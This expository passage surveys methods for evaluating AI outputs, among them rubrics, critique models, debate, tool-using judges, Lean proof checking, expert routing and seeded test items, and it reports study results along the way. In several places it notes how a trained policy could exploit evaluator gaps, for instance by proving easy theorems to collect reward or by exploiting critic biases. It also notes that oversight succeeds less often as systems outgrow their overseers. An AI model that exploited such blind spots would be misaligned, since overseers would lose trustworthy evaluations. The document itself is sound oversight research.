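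Even with human-written rubrics, the judges in the table were wrong on 15% to 27% of pairs. Some judges noted that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway because it explained things better. Others counted the criteria each answer met, as if all mattered equally. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that a weak judge couldn't tell expert writing from a model's even with a rubric. So a rubric can replace knowledge of what to look for, but applying some criteria still takes skill.

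Judges also need to know how much each criterion matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had two leading models grade the severity of the same 171 omissions from clinical notes. They gave the same grade 66% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. A written severity scale made the grades stricter. A clinician who checked 12 grades based on that scale agreed with nine and differed by one step on the other three.

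Rubrics can also provide the reward for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model turned each reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A policy's reward could then depend on the weighted share of criteria its answer met.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians add to such rubrics. They took 7,034 medical questions from public preference data and had three physicians choose the better answer to each. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions, which implies that any two agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the original users' labels only 60% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that fitted the physicians' majority choice, and physicians revised it.

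Training on the draft rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 5.2 to 21.2, and training on the revised rubrics raised it to 22.9. The revised rubrics had a larger advantage on HealthBench as a whole (51.0 against 46.9), but the drafts did better on a test of medical safety (85.3 against 81.7). The drafts already drew on the physicians' choices, so this comparison doesn't show how well a model could do without experts. It may also understate what experts can add, because the project used only about five minutes of physicians' time per question.

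A rubric covers only the mistakes and omissions its author thought of. A policy trained on it has no reason to avoid the others.

### Critiques

An evaluator who would never notice a bug may still recognize it once somebody points to the line. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticize summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. But the models' yes-or-no verdicts suggested that they could detect some flaws they couldn't describe, and their criticisms can't help people find those.

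In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had typically used Python for five years. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, and other contractors reviewed the programs to find them. A critic model found substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know a particular Python library. On bugs that arose naturally, reviewers with the critic's help wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself.

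The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it claimed to find a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. There was no answer key, so some contractors may also have believed a false objection.

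An evaluator who can't tell valid objections from invalid ones can do worse with a critic than without one. Suppose that 20% of answers are flawed and that an evaluator working alone approves every answer, so they are wrong 20% of the time. A critic then objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 30% of the sound ones. If the evaluator believes every objection, they will wrongly approve 4% of all answers and wrongly reject 24%, so they will be wrong 28% of the time. If they believe 90% of the valid objections and 20% of the invalid ones, they will be wrong about 10% of the time.

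People may rely heavily on the help they get. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes in how they showed the product. With an AI judge's findings on screen, the majority marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Without the findings, reviewers marked it wrong in 26% of the same scenes on average. Part of the gap may come from comparing a majority with an average. Reviewers could also accept a finding with a thumbs-up, which made agreeing easy. They spent longer on each advertisement with the findings (a median of 4.1 minutes, against 2.9), so they may have looked more carefully and caught real mistakes. Without trusted verdicts on the scenes, we can't tell whether the help made them more accurate.

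McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels from assisted contractors. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which a policy could learn to exploit.

### Debate

A critic's objection may need checking too, and one way to do this is to let another model reply. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

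| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also generated several versions of each argument, sometimes 16 or more, and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. This lowered the LLM judges' accuracy when they heard from a single adviser, much as training against unqualified evaluators can. It raised their accuracy in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more from the selection.

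These judges lacked information rather than skill. They could understand the passages the debaters quoted, and the software guaranteed the quotations were real. A judge who can't follow a proof gains much less from seeing its disputed line. The researchers also screened their human judges, keeping 21 of 30.

A later experiment found a smaller benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what people believed before each debate, so that what they already knew wouldn't be credited to the method. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). On related subtopics accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so this isn't evidence that the benefit carried over. Debate had mixed effects on weaker language models acting as judges,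 and in some settings it made them less accurate.

Debate also works less well as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden backdoors in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but success in every game declined as that system grew stronger.

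### Tools and proof checkers

A judge sometimes needs facts that aren't in the answer. If an AI agent reports that it has updated a database, a judge who reads only the report can't confirm the update. A judge may also need to look up whether a drug dose matches current guidelines.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that can obtain such evidence. They choose a check, observe the result and add it to their notes, repeating these steps until they have enough for a verdict. A check might involve running a program, querying a database or searching the literature. Giving several copies of a model different names and asking each for the same overall score doesn't count as gathering evidence, because none of them checks anything new.

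The survey compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary LLM judges. The benchmarks mostly test preferences, so many of their items may not require outside evidence. Tools should help more where the judge's verdict depends on information missing from its input.

A tool can carry out a check, but the judge still has to choose the right one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run the programs they judged, but they used only a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. A judge with a search engine has to suspect a claim before looking it up, and then decide which source to trust.

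For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean removes most of this difficulty by checking every step. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that Lean can check. The conjecture is a central problem about how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. Someone who can't follow the proof can use Lean to check whether it is valid.

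The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If that statement differs from the conjecture, a valid proof can be worthless. For example, a theorem about all networks with certain properties is easy to prove if a mistake in a definition means that no network has them. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. That is usually far less work than checking the proof.

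The checker also can't test whether a theorem is worth proving. If a policy earned a reward for every accepted proof and could choose its own theorems, it would earn the most by proving easy ones.

### Sending items to the right evaluator

Developers don't need one evaluator who is competent at everything. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that standard training methods treat all feedback as equally reliable, even though each person is more reliable on some parts of a task than on others.

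Suppose a chemist and a lawyer are each right on 90% of pairs in their own field and 60% in the other's. If developers assign pairs at random, 75% of the labels will be right. Sending every pair to the right specialist raises this to 90%. If one pair in five goes to the wrong specialist, 84% of the labels will be right, which is still most of the gain.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that an evaluator who makes more mistakes can be more informative. A perfect evaluator always prefers the better output, so the labels don't show how much better it is. An evaluator who makes Bradley–Terry errors picks the better output more often when the difference in quality is larger, so developers can estimate that difference from repeated labels. This works only if they know how noisy the evaluator is and the errors are random.

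Routing also requires a competent evaluator. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares how they respond. All had run such tests for at least two years, but they were right only 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% when they were confident. Their majority was right on 24 of the 50. The paper attributes the majority's failure to shared errors, but pooling independent guesses wouldn't have helped either. An LLM judge that answered only half the items did somewhat better on those, with a kappa of 0.31, although the uncertainty was large (0.03 to 0.56). For questions like these, developers would have to wait for the test results.

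### Qualification tests and seeded items

Developers can find competent evaluators by testing candidates first. Suppose the test has 20 pairs with known answers and a pass mark of 15. Someone who is right 90% of the time will pass about 99% of the time, compared with about 13% for someone who is right 60% of the time and about 2% for someone who guesses.

How well the test works depends on which items it includes. The type B raters, who judge by a visible cue such as length, are right on 90% of the pairs where the cue helps. If the cue helps on all 20 test items, they will pass as easily as an expert. If it misleads on eight of the 20, they will pass only about 4% of the time. Whoever writes the test therefore needs to know which cues mislead people, as well as which answers are right.

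Khan and colleagues chose their human judges by how well candidates agreed with each other and explained their choices. This method needs no answer key, but it would also favor people who share a mistake and can explain it well.

After hiring annotators, developers can mix seeded items, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to use these items to decide who gets a bonus. They conclude that seeded items should have highly certain answers and should look like ordinary items, so that annotators can't save their effort for the seeded ones.

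Certainty matters because careful people often disagree about which answer is better. If 95% of careful annotators would choose A, someone who chooses at random soon stands out. If only 60% would choose A, it takes about $(0.45/0.10)^2 \approx 20$ times as many items to tell a careful annotator from a random one.

Annotators also adjust their effort to how closely the company checks. Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the company's loss from not seeing that effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of seeded items. Going from 10 items to 100 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 4.5. In experiments with paid annotators, the seeded items revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer.

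However, items with very certain answers tend to be easy, so a diligent annotator who lacks the knowledge for harder items could still earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues also use a reward model to help choose their seeded items. If that model is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, an annotator who knows better could lose the bonus.

### Who can write the answer key

A single expert may not be reliable enough to write the answer key used to check an evaluator. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), two physicians agreed 80% to 89% of the time on whether an answer was correct, depending on which model had written it. If physicians err independently and equally often, each is wrong on roughly 6% to 11% of answers. An evaluator who was always right would appear to make that many mistakes when checked against one physician's key.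 Keeping only the items on which several physicians agree would remove most of the errors in the key, but also many of the hard cases.

Developers can get around this by inserting flaws themselves. A programmer who removes a safety check from a working program knows exactly what is wrong with it, even if they would never have noticed the omission in someone else's code. McAleese and colleagues obtained their bugs this way, and made them harder to find by asking contractors to confirm that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Someone with moderate skill can therefore write test items that they couldn't solve themselves.

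These items still have limits. People can insert only the mistakes they understand, and the inserted bugs in the study differed from those that models make naturally. The original program may also contain an unnoticed bug, and an evaluator who finds it may get no credit. As a policy improves, it makes new kinds of mistakes, so developers have to keep writing new items.

### Screening LLM judges

An LLM judge can take the same tests as a person, and developers can rule out some poor judges before they have an answer key. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose six steps and try the first five on an AI coach for dental hygiene students:

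1. Decide what the coach should do well, and leave anything that needs an exact check to code.
2. Look for missing, impossible or constant scores.
3. Compare the scores of judges that run on local computers with those of larger commercial judges.
4. Test whether a judge favors models from its own family or from the source of the training data.
5. See whether the choice between two coaching models depends on which judge scores them.
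6. Have experts grade the answers independently, and compare the judges with them.

The screening found that one of the coaching models had produced answers that were cut off, and that one commercial judge had reported invented facts that no other judge reported. Only an expert could tell whether those reports were false alarms or real errors that the other judges missed.

Two of the three local judges passed the third step on six of seven measures. But a judge passes a measure whenever its agreement with the commercial judges can't be distinguished statistically from their agreement with each other. A small sample makes passing easier because it leaves more uncertainty. A judge that shares the commercial judges' mistakes would also pass, as DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, and no dental expert has yet graded the answers.

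Expert labels can also show which parts of the work to give to a judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared an LLM judge with experts who had classified about 150 information sources. The judge scored an F1 of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, on whether a source was state-controlled. It scored 0.81 on which of six types a source belonged to, or 0.75 if rare types count as much as common ones. Developers could let the judge decide whether sources are state-controlled and have experts review the rarer types.
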